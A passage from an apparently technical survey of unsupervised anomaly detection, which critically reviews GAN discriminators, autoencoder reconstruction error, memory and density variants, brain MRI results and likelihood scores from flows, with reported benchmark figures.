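When the generator is imperfect, the discriminator's output varies with the generator's mistakes. Suppose one product variant makes up 2% of the normal data and 4% of the generated samples. The best discriminator gives it a score of 1/3, which counts as suspicious, although nothing is wrong with the product. A normal variant that the generator never produces gets a score of 1.

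Most anomalies lie where the normal data and the generated samples both have zero density, so the formula for the optimal discriminator becomes 0/0. Such points add nothing to the training objective, whatever the discriminator outputs, so its output there is extrapolated from other regions. The theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU classifiers suggests that this extrapolation can be badly wrong, since a discriminator is a two-class classifier. Far from the data, its output will usually approach 0 or 1, and nothing in the objective ensures that it approaches 0.

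A discriminator can still be useful partway through training, while the generator's samples are flawed and scattered around the normal data, but its quality then depends on when training stops. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) scored surveillance video with a discriminator trained in the usual way and found that its AUROC fluctuated sharply even between consecutive epochs (passes through the training data).

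The results from the detectors in the previous section mostly agree with the theory. On retinal scans, the raw discriminator output had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.89 for AnoGAN's full score. Schlegl and colleagues caught 51% of the fluid patches with the raw output and 73% with the full score, at almost the same false alarm rate.

For ALAD, Zenati and colleagues used the theoretical argument to justify scoring with the discriminator's features instead of its output. This discriminator compares an input paired with itself to the input paired with its reconstruction. If reconstruction is perfect, the two pairs are identical and the output is no better than a guess. In their tests, the raw output scored 0.504 on house numbers and 0.540 on CIFAR-10, while the features scored 0.575 and 0.607. The gap was much smaller on the KDD99 network records, with F1 scores of 0.929 for the output and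 0.950 for the features. The output can still carry some signal because real training stops short of the optimum.

### MAD-GAN and the water plants

Some detectors keep the discriminator's output in the score anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *MAD-GAN*, applied the idea to industrial sensor readings. Both of their networks are LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. They compress the sensor channels to a handful of weighted combinations and cut the recording into overlapping windows of 30 to 300 readings. For each window they search for a matching code, much as AnoGAN does, and then combine two terms at each time $t$:

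$$L_t = \lambda\,\mathrm{Res}(x_t) + (1-\lambda)\,D(x_t)$$

$\mathrm{Res}$ is a residual like AnoGAN's. The final score for each time averages $L_t$ over all windows that contain it. The formula as printed has a sign problem because an anomaly should raise the residual and lower $D$, which moves the two terms in opposite directions. Presumably the software reverses the sign of one term.

The test data come from two working testbeds in Singapore. SWaT, a small water-treatment plant, has 51 sensors and actuators and underwent 36 staged attacks. WADI, a water-distribution network, has 103 sensors and actuators and underwent 15 attacks. In one attack on WADI, the attacker changed a tank's reported level from 76% to 10%, so the system pumped in more water until the tank overflowed.

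MAD-GAN's best F1 score on SWaT was 0.77, with 99% precision and 64% recall. An autoencoder scored 0.61 and EGBAD 0.51. On WADI, MAD-GAN only narrowly beat the autoencoder, 0.37 to 0.34.

Li and colleagues also write that MAD-GAN achieved nearly 100% precision and recall on SWaT, but no single setting achieved both. The setting with 99.98% recall had a precision of 12.2%. Attacks make up about 12.0% of the test readings, so that detector must have flagged roughly 98% of all readings. The equivalent setting on WADI flagged about 93%. Flagging every reading would have done almost as well, and the argument that operators can tolerate some false alarms doesn't justify this many.

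MAD-GAN is weak evidence for using the discriminator as a detector because it reports no result for the discriminator term alone, so the LSTMs or the reconstruction may account for the whole improvement. Recall also varied widely from one training epoch to the next, as it would if the discriminator were unstable.

### Generating samples at the edge of the normal data

If the discriminator fails because it lacks useful counterexamples, an obvious remedy is to supply some, and these "negatives" don't have to be real anomalies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, wanted them close to the normal data, and a small experiment shows why. They used two clusters of points in a plane as the normal data, plus 100 negatives on which the classifier was trained to make uncertain predictions. The classifier stayed overconfident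 around the clusters when the negatives were spread over a square of side 100, but was confident only on the clusters themselves when the same number were spread over a square of side 40.

To get such negatives for images, they changed what the generator aims for. Its loss has two parts:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P(y|x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

$P(y|x)$ is the output of a classifier for the normal classes, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The first term is small when the classifier gives a sample nearly equal class probabilities, which pushes the generator away from the normal data. The second is the usual GAN term, which pulls the generator back by favoring samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Together, they should place the samples at the edge of the normal data. The classifier is trained to label normal images correctly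 and to give the generated samples nearly equal class probabilities. The discriminator still separates real images from generated ones, but it is used only in training. The classifier is the detector, and low confidence marks an anomaly.

With house numbers as normal data, the share of scene photographs detected rose from 46.3% to 98.9%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, so most scenes were still missed. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier was also an unusually poor starting point, with an AUROC of 0.407 against scenes, which is worse than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 0.95 with a different classifier.

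The generated samples may also fail to surround the normal data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) reports that on simple synthetic data the samples lay near the edge of the normal data but didn't cover the whole edge, which weakened the detector. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) describes the same failure even after much tuning. If a GAN can't surround the normal data in a few dimensions, it is unlikely to do so for photographs with 3,072 dimensions.

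### Random noise as a penalty

RCGAN, the detector that Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, propose, tackles the 0/0 problem head-on. It starts from a bidirectional GAN like ALAD's and gives the discriminator of inputs and codes a third kind of example, random noise with density $t(x)$, which it must also reject. Leaving out the codes, the best discriminator becomes

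$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_g(x) + t(x)}$$

Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the denominator is never zero, and the output is 0 wherever normal data cannot occur. Yang and colleagues also prove that the best generator has density $\max(0, \beta p(x) - t(x))$ for some $\beta$ between 1 and 2. Substituting this into the formula gives a constant output of $1/(1+\beta)$ wherever the generator still produces samples and a lower output everywhere else, as a detector requires.

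The penalty can make rare normal inputs look like anomalies. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and the noise density is 0.1, a common input with $p(x) = 0.2$ gets 0.4, while a rare one with $p(x) = 0.01$ gets about 0.09. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect it to matter when training data are plentiful and real anomalies lie far from the normal data, because a model without the penalty could then learn the rare cases.

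The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the detector, because RCGAN computes its score from a different discriminator. That discriminator compares an input with its reconstruction, and the noise affects it only indirectly.

Adding the noise raised RCGAN's F1 score from 0.649 to 0.758 on thyroid records and from 0.509 to 0.541 on heart recordings. The heart gain is smaller than the error bar of 0.058. The thyroid gain is more convincing, but that test has only about 47 anomalies, so the gain amounts to about five more patients detected.

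*Spot The Odd One Out* (Dehghanian, Saravani and colleagues, 2023) later added the same kind of noise to ALAD. F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.443 on the thyroid records, though Isolation Forest scores 0.70 there. It rose from 0.515 to 0.555 on the heart recordings and stayed flat on KDD99. On images, the noise improved results for CIFAR-10 and slightly worsened them for house numbers. I would expect modest gains on images because of their high dimensionality. Noise can fill the space around a thyroid record, which has only six measurements. In the 3,072 dimensions of an image, noise is just coloured static, and a discriminator can learn to reject it without learning much about what separates photographs from other images.

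### Learning to recognise a bad reconstruction

Zaheer and colleagues changed the question that the discriminator answers. Their generator is an autoencoder that removes added noise from its input, trained against a discriminator in the usual way. They then freeze it and retrain the discriminator for just 75 steps to separate good reconstructions from bad ones. The good examples are real images and the generator's current reconstructions. The bad ones come from two sources:

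- An old copy of the generator, saved after the first epoch, produces blurry reconstructions.
- The average of two such blurry images, passed through the current generator, imitates what happens when an anomaly goes in.

The current generator reconstructs a new image, and the discriminator scores the reconstruction. This can detect an anomaly that the generator reproduces fairly well, if small distortions remain.

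The main test used video of a walkway where pedestrians are normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are anomalies. The AUROC for individual frames rose from 0.929 to 0.981, and the swings between epochs largely disappeared. Either source of bad examples helped by itself, raising the AUROC to 0.951 with the old generator and 0.959 with the averaged images.

When Zaheer and colleagues skipped the last pass through the current generator and gave the discriminator the averaged images directly, alongside the old generator's output, the AUROC fell to 0.885, below the untreated baseline. The discriminator probably learned to detect two overlaid images, which never occur at test time, when every image it scores comes from the current generator.

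### When real anomalies differ from the negatives

Lee and colleagues test this most clearly, because they also trained their classifier with borrowed negatives, which are real images from another dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of training. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes.

| Normal data | Anomalies | No negatives | Borrowed negatives | Generated negatives |
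|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.626 | 0.999 (same dataset) | 0.976 |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 0.646 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | LSUN | 0.618 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.466 | 0.999 (same dataset) | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.396 | 0.318 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.407 | 0.348 | 0.751 |

CIFAR-10 photographs were excellent negatives for a classifier of house numbers, and what it learned carried over to other photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as negatives, however, recognised house numbers almost perfectly and got worse at everything else. With generated negatives, its results were more even, but it recognised house numbers much less well than when it had trained on real ones.

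Giving the negatives a separate class made the problem worse. The CIFAR-10 classifier still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, but scored 0.056 against scenes, so nearly every scene looked more normal than the normal photographs. (The text names house numbers as the normal data here, but the accuracies match CIFAR-10.) *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* nevertheless favours a separate class, on the assumption that the negatives lie close around the normal data. The two findings are compatible because a separate class works if the negatives surround the normal data, and house numbers lie to one side of it.

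### Choosing the discriminator with real outliers

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trains a discriminator to separate normal data from a mixture of real outliers and generated fakes, because real outliers alone would never cover every anomaly that might appear. The discriminator works on features from an existing classifier instead of pixels, so it is a small addition to a system already in use. Kong and Ramanan attribute the poor record of GAN discriminators to unstable training, and find that a small number of real outliers is enough to select a good discriminator from the many versions produced during training.

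Using labelled anomalies to choose the model is a sensible fix, but detection is then no longer unsupervised, even if the labels never enter the loss. The choice matters more when training is less stable. If recall varies widely between epochs, most of the detector's performance may come from picking the right epoch.

Kong and Ramanan at least make this step explicit. Lee and colleagues say their GAN version was trained only on normal data, but they used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose among 126 combinations of settings. Zaheer and colleagues ended the first stage of training after 20 to 30 epochs because the baseline did best in that range, which they could only know from labelled anomalies. Their method depends less on this choice, since the retrained discriminator did about equally well from many starting points.

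An engineer who has a few examples of real faults should use them to choose the detector, then test it on kinds of fault that weren't used to choose it. Without such examples, the engineer should expect worse results than these papers report.

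## Reconstruction error in autoencoders and when it misses anomalies

An autoencoder reconstructs an input in one pass, without a discriminator or a search for a code. Its usual anomaly score is the mean squared error between an input $x$, made up of $n$ numbers, and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score assumes that a network trained to compress and rebuild only normal data will rebuild anomalies badly. Given a brain scan with a tumour, the network should return the same brain without the tumour, so the error should show where the tumour is.

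Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) point out in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that training supports only half of this assumption. The loss rewards the network for reconstructing normal images well, but it does not penalize the network for reconstructing anomalies well, because the network never sees any during training. A network that copied every input unchanged would have a perfect training loss but could not detect any anomalies.

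### Allowing for how much each value varies

Mean squared error treats an error of 0.2 as equally serious wherever it occurs. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, use the fact that a VAE's decoder can output a variance as well as a mean for each number in the input. Their method draws $L$ codes from the distribution that the encoder assigns to $x$, decodes each one, and averages the log-density that the decoder gives to the original input:

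$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(x|z^{(l)}), \qquad z^{(l)} \sim q(z|x)$$

An and Cho score each input by its reconstruction probability, which estimates the reconstruction term of the VAE's density bound. A low value marks an anomaly. With a Gaussian decoder, an error of size $e$ in a value with standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes $-e^2/2\sigma^2$ to the score, plus a term that depends only on $\sigma$. An error of 0.2 therefore lowers the score by 2 where $\sigma$ is 0.1, but by only 0.125 where $\sigma$ is 0.4.

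An and Cho argue that a probability is easier to threshold than an error because 1% means the same for any data. For continuous data, however, their score is a probability density, which depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its density by 1,000, so engineers still have to set the threshold separately for each dataset.

To test the score, An and Cho left one MNIST digit at a time out of training and treated it as the anomaly. The VAE beat an autoencoder on nine of the ten digits, with an average AUROC of 0.731 against 0.685. When the missing digit was 1, both models usually scored 1s as more normal than the digits they had been trained on, with AUROCs of 0.136 and 0.135. According to An and Cho, the networks had learned to reconstruct a 1 because it is just a vertical stroke, which also appears in digits such as 4, 7 and 9.

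They also trained both models on normal KDD99 traffic and treated attacks as anomalies. The VAE scored 0.944 on probing attacks and between 0.777 and 0.795 on the other three kinds. The autoencoder scored within 0.005 of the VAE on every kind except denial-of-service attacks, where it scored 0.727 and the VAE scored 0.795. Allowing for variance improves detection modestly, but it doesn't help with the digit 1.

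Performance also varies widely with the object inspected. *Variational Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of VAE on the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, using a score that compares both images and latent codes. The standard VAE's AUROC ranged from 0.63 on cables to 0.97 on hazelnuts. A version with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, raised the average AUROC for nine non-textured objects from 0.79 to 0.84, but did worse than the standard VAE on leather and wood.

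### Zero error at any distance

The digit 1 resembles parts of the training data, but an autoencoder can also perfectly reconstruct a point arbitrarily far from all of that data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. These directions span a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and PCA reconstructs a point by projecting it onto that surface. Suppose the data are centred on zero, each data point $x$ is a row vector, and the columns of a matrix $V$ are the $d$ directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. The reconstruction of $x$ is then $\hat{x} = xVV^\top$.

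Now take any $d$ numbers $c$ and let $a = cV^\top$, which is a point on the surface. Since the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\hat{a} = aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

The error is exactly zero. The size of $c$ is unlimited, so $a$ can lie arbitrarily far away. Moving outwards along the surface from the edge of the projected data takes $a$ far from every training point at once.

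If the normal data fill the diagonal segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), used earlier as a toy generator, PCA with one direction fits the line through it. The anomaly (0.5, −0.5) is projected to (0, 0) and gets an error of 0.25, but the point (100, 100) gets an error of 0 because it lies on the line, even though it is far from the normal data. AnoGAN's residual can miss such points too if its search can use codes outside the training range.

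A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices, behaves the same way. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the best one finds the same surface as PCA, though it may use different coordinates for points on that surface. Its encoder is $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and its decoder is $C^{-1}V^\top$. Multiplying them cancels $C$ and leaves $VV^\top$, so the same proof applies. Extra linear layers don't help, because their matrices multiply into a single matrix.

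Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes show that this isn't enough to prevent the problem, again with data on a diagonal line. For the segment above, one possible autoencoder is

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + 2), \qquad \hat{x} = \tfrac{h-2}{2}\,(1, 1)$$

The autoencoder reconstructs every normal point perfectly. It also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, since $h$ is 202 and the output is (100, 100), with an error of 0. For (−100, −100), $h$ is 0 and the output is (−1, −1), with an error of 9,801. This detector catches extreme values in only one direction because the unit switches off just beyond one end of the data and stays active beyond the other.

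Larger ReLU networks can fail for the same reason. Such a network is linear far enough from the data, a property Hein and colleagues use in their proof, so an autoencoder may continue a pattern indefinitely. The error may still rise outside the data if the encoder and decoder no longer match well there.

### Beyond the data and between clusters

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on points in a plane, compressing two numbers to one, and mapped the reconstruction error over the whole plane. With ReLU units and a single Gaussian cluster, the error was almost zero in an area well outside the data, lower than in much of the area the data occupied. These low-error areas were even larger when the points were scattered around a curve. They result from extrapolation, in which the network continues a pattern beyond the training examples.

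With two clusters, the network also accurately reconstructed points in the empty space between them. Replacing ReLU units with sigmoid units stopped the extrapolation, because sigmoid units level off for very large and very small inputs, but it did not prevent this interpolation. Points in a band between the clusters still had lower errors than many normal points. Sigmoid units are also hard to train in deep networks.

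Restricting codes to the range seen in training would catch (100, 100), but it can miss a point between two clusters, because that point's code can lie well inside the range.

For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from all over the latent space, passed the resulting images through the autoencoder again, and looked for low errors. A code outside the region occupied by the training data produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits, yet had an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47. After training on 0 and 1 instead, a code between the two classes produced a blend of the digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. (These errors can't be averages over pixels, because pixel values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.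 They are presumably sums.)

These experiments show that such images exist but don't measure how often a detector would encounter one. Bouman and Heskes searched for them among the decoder's outputs, where low errors are most likely. The problem appeared only with some choices of digits and random starts, and some low-error regions disappeared from one epoch to the next. One region outside the bulk of the training data contained only slanted 1s, which a detector should accept.

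In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) tested a reproduction of the same autoencoder on real digits. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal data and the other seven digits as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.866. A detector can therefore score reasonably well on a benchmark and still miss anomalies that an attacker or a chance fault could produce.

### Wide codes and shared features

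Several researchers have blamed missed anomalies on the network learning to copy its input when the code is long enough. Cai and colleagues reply that a short code prevents this. If $D$ features enter a linear bottleneck and the code has $d$ numbers, copying every input would require a $D \times d$ matrix and a $d \times D$ matrix whose product is the identity. That imposes $D^2$ equations on $2Dd$ unknowns, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible when $d < D/2$. In fact, a linear bottleneck cannot copy every input whenever $d < D$, because the product's rank is at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$.

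However, a detector can fail without copying every input. PCA with one direction reproduces (100, 100) perfectly even though it can't copy the whole plane, and the digit autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes had a code of only two numbers. Cai and colleagues also accept that an autoencoder with a short code may rebuild some lesions. They argue that the code should carry just enough information to describe normal images, and they tested this by changing its length. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain MRI scans.

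| Code length | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A length of 4 worked best for the X-rays but would have worked poorly for the Brain Tumor collection. Cai and colleagues found the best lengths by checking results on labelled anomalies, which they acknowledge is a drawback. An engineer without labelled anomalies has no obvious way to choose the length.

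Another explanation is that normal images and anomalies are built from the same parts. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, point out, for example, that a network that can draw every local edge in the normal images can combine those edges into something abnormal. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, likewise note that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

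Shared features are a particular problem when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 photographs and got an AUROC of 0.175 for house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images. The network had learned to rebuild foliage, fur and bodywork, so a blank image was easy to reconstruct. The network detected random noise perfectly, which shows that it had not simply learned to copy its input.

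### Reconstructing too much or too little

Yamaç and colleagues describe two opposite ways in which reconstruction can fail. Suppose that normal data in three-dimensional space lie along either the $x$-axis or the $y$-axis. An ideal autoencoder would reproduce exactly the union of these two lines. The $xy$-plane, the smallest flat surface containing both lines, is called their join, and the origin, the only point they share, is called their meet.

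If a network reproduces the whole join, it misses the anomaly (1, 1, 0), which gets an error of zero although it lies at a distance of 1 from either line. Yamaç and colleagues call this "join blindness". A network with too little capacity may keep only what the different kinds of normal data have in common. They call this tendency "meet preference". In the extreme case, the network reproduces only the meet, and the normal point (1, 0, 0) gets an error, which causes a false alarm.

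The example also shows why a linear autoencoder can't solve the problem. If it reproduces (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it must also reproduce their sum, (1, 1, 0). A nonlinear network can avoid this, but nothing in ordinary training makes it do so. The geometric account is exact only if the network maps each input to the nearest point it can reproduce, which real networks do only approximately.

Both failures help explain why results vary with code length. A code that is too long can represent anomalies too, while a shorter one may discard normal variation. Yamaç and colleagues raised the AUROC on the 4, 5 and 7 test from 0.866 to 0.893 just by lengthening the code from two numbers to nine.

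Their tests on degraded photographs show that reconstruction scores can be misleading. A plain autoencoder trained on sharp photographs reconstructed both sharp and blurred images almost perfectly, so its AUROC across seven tests with blur was only 0.568. A VAE did much worse, at 0.133. It smoothed away fine detail, which added little error on images that were already smooth, and its mean squared error on the most strongly blurred images was about a ninth of its error on sharp ones.

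### Storing normal patterns

One way to stop a decoder from drawing anomalies is to restrict the codes it receives. Gong and colleagues put a memory between the encoder and decoder, in a design called MemAE. The memory contains $N$ vectors $m_1, \dots, m_N$, which the network learns during training and which then stay fixed. For each new input, MemAE takes these steps:

1. Compare the code $z$ with every memory vector and turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
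2. Set small weights to zero, usually with a cutoff between $1/N$ and $3/N$, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Replace the code with the weighted average $\hat{z} = \sum_i w_i m_i$ and decode that.

The MemAE decoder receives only mixtures of stored normal patterns. In one example, a MemAE trained on the digit 5 reconstructed a 9 as a 5 of similar shape, while a plain autoencoder reproduced the 9. The cutoff matters because a mixture of many memory vectors could still approximate an anomaly.

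The gains from adding a memory to the autoencoder were mostly small. When each class in turn was treated as normal, the average AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. On video of a pedestrian walkway, it rose from 0.917 to 0.941. Gong and colleagues got about half of the walkway gain without a memory, by penalising large values in an ordinary autoencoder's code.

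Adding a memory can also worsen detection. In Cai and colleagues' tests on BraTS2021, MemAE scored 0.639, compared with 0.826 for a plain autoencoder with the same code length. Bouman and Heskes warn that the memory severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct, which would raise the errors on normal inputs too.

### Scoring the code as well as the error

A detector can also check whether the code is unusual. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* introduces DAGMM, which trains an autoencoder together with a Gaussian mixture that models the joint density of the code and the reconstruction error. DAGMM treats points with low density as anomalies. In the example with the diagonal line, (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is far outside the range of normal codes, so a density model like this should flag it.

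Using latent codes to detect anomalies works only if anomalies have unusual codes. Bouman and Heskes note that an anomaly may share a region of the latent space with normal data, particularly where two normal classes border each other. DAGMM's results vary accordingly. On KDD99, with attacks as the normal data, its F1 score of 0.937 was barely above the 0.934 that Gong and colleagues got with a plain autoencoder. When Yoon and colleagues held out one MNIST digit at a time, DAGMM's AUROC averaged 0.423, worse than chance and well below a plain autoencoder's 0.677.

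### Penalising whatever the model reconstructs too well

Yoon and colleagues target the missing half of the training objective directly. Their normalized autoencoder turns the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp(-\ell(x)/T)$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature, and $\Omega$ is whatever number makes the density integrate to 1. A low error means a high density. Because the total probability is fixed, the model can't give low errors to everything. Training maximises the likelihood of the normal data, which means following the gradient

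$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\nabla \ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}[\nabla \ell(x')]\Big)$$

downhill. The first term lowers the error on normal data. The second raises it on samples $x'$ drawn from the model's own density, which are mostly inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well. If it can rebuild some kind of anomaly, that anomaly should eventually turn up among the samples, and training then makes its reconstruction worse.

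Finding those samples is hard. Yoon and colleagues start from a random code and move it, adding noise, towards codes whose decoded images the autoencoder reconstructs well. They then decode the result and continue the search in pixel space. With one MNIST digit held out, this procedure gave an average AUROC of 0.955. Starting the search at training images gave only 0.679, because the search then stayed near the normal data and never reached the distant images that the autoencoder also reconstructs well.

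With Yoon and colleagues' model, the AUROC for the digit 1 rose to 0.919, from 0.131 with a plain autoencoder. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it rose from 0.175 to 0.920 on house numbers and from 0.006 to 0.963 on plain grey images. These gains are much larger than those from adding a memory, though they come from different tests. Training is more complicated, since every step requires a search for samples, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the model had to start as a trained ordinary autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues also used a separate set of anomalies to choose the model's settings.

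### Training on damaged inputs

A denoising autoencoder learns to recover a clean normal input from a noisy copy. Most anomalies don't resemble the added noise, so learning to remove that noise may not teach the model to remove them. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, denoising raised the average AUROC for held-out digits from 0.677 to 0.731 but left the result for house numbers at 0.175.

Yamaç and colleagues add a penalty for staying too close to the damaged input. If $s$ is a normal input, $\tilde{s}$ its damaged version and $\hat{s}$ the network's reconstruction of $\tilde{s}$, the loss is

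$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the damaged one until the gap reaches $\alpha$ times the size of the damage. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives a denoising autoencoder. In a further step, Yamaç and colleagues freeze the network and train a second, nested autoencoder on its codes in the same way.

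On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the new loss alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. The nested autoencoder brought it to 0.909, and a penalty that encourages sparse codes brought it to 0.928. The loss helped far more on degraded photographs, where the AUROC averaged over 16 tests rose from 0.504 to 0.929. Training included blur among its kinds of damage but not rain or underwater distortion, yet the AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater distortion. The guarantee that Yamaç and colleagues prove covers only the kinds of damage sampled during training, so a very different anomaly could still go undetected.

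### Brain scans and the brightness problem

Brain imaging is one of the main practical uses of these models. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly segmentation in brain MR images* (2021), by Baur, Denner and colleagues, compared how well autoencoders and GANs mark diseased areas. The same year, Meissen and colleagues found that a simple brightness threshold could match or beat such models.

The threshold works because tumours and some other lesions look bright on FLAIR, a type of MRI scan that suppresses the signal from fluid. An autoencoder that returns a darker, blurrier image of the brain will also have large errors at bright lesions. A good detection score therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned what healthy anatomy looks like.

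This matters for interpreting the BraTS2021 results of Cai and colleagues. They used only FLAIR scans, because these are the most sensitive to tumours, and compared reconstruction methods with one another but not with a brightness threshold. Their normal images were tumour-free slices from patients with tumours, so differences in slice position may also have helped the detectors.

The ranking of methods also depended on the task. With a code length of 16, the plain autoencoder was slightly better than a VAE at identifying slices with tumours (AUROC 0.826 against 0.806). The VAE was better at outlining the tumour. Its best Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' outline from 0 to 1, was 0.47, against 0.39 for the autoencoder and 0.31 for MemAE. Cai and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder with the right code length beats the alternatives on all four of their datasets, but this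 is true only for classifying whole images. They also tuned the code length only for the plain autoencoder.

In 2025, Bercea and colleagues tested how well models restore healthy anatomy. This checks the original assumption more directly, and a brightness threshold can't pass the test because it produces no reconstruction.

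## Likelihood scores and why they can rank anomalies as normal

A model trained by maximum likelihood on normal images often gives anomalies a higher density than the normal data, so a detector that flags low densities misses them. This is unexpected because a probability density, unlike reconstruction error, must integrate to 1. Raising the density of normal data should therefore leave little for anomalies.

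### How the models compute a density

A normalizing flow needs a network that is invertible and whose effect on volume is cheap to calculate. Most flows achieve this with affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, copies $x_a$ unchanged, and uses it to shift and stretch $x_b$:

$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) \odot e^{s(x_a)}$$

An ordinary neural network computes $s$ and $t$, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The layer is easy to invert because $y_a$ equals $x_a$ and therefore gives the same $s$ and $t$. The layer stretches element $i$ of $x_b$ by $e^{s_i}$, so its log-determinant is the sum of the $s_i$. The flow stacks many such layers, varying which part stays fixed, and adds their log-determinants to the log-density of the final code.

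Suppose the input is two neighbouring pixels with values 0.50 and 0.52. The layer copies the first, predicts that the second will be the same ($t = -0.50$), and multiplies the difference by 20, which gives 0.4. A standard Gaussian has a log-density of −1.0 at 0.4, and the scaling adds ln 20, or 3.0, so the second pixel contributes 2.0 nats (natural-log units). If its value were 0.80 instead, the scaled difference would be 6 and the pixel would contribute −15.9 nats. A flow gives a high density to inputs whose parts it can predict precisely from one another.

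An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN assigns an explicit probability to each of the 256 levels that a colour value can take. If it gave every actual value in an image a probability of 1/8, encoding each value would take 3 bits, and a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, would take 9,216 bits.

A VAE gives only a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. If the encoder outputs independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, the divergence term in that bound is

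$$\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A VAE's lower bound falls short of $\log p(x)$ by the divergence between the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ and the model's true distribution of codes for $x$. This gap may differ between normal inputs and anomalies, so the VAE's ranking can reflect encoder errors as well as differences in density.

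Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log2-likelihood divided by the number of input values. A lower score means a higher density, and guessing uniformly among 256 pixel values scores 8. Flows treat pixels as continuous, so researchers add a little random noise to the whole-number pixel values during training. This makes the flows' scores roughly comparable with PixelCNN's.

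### House numbers rank as more normal than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on several image collections and used it to score images from other collections. One of the training collections was FashionMNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
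| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
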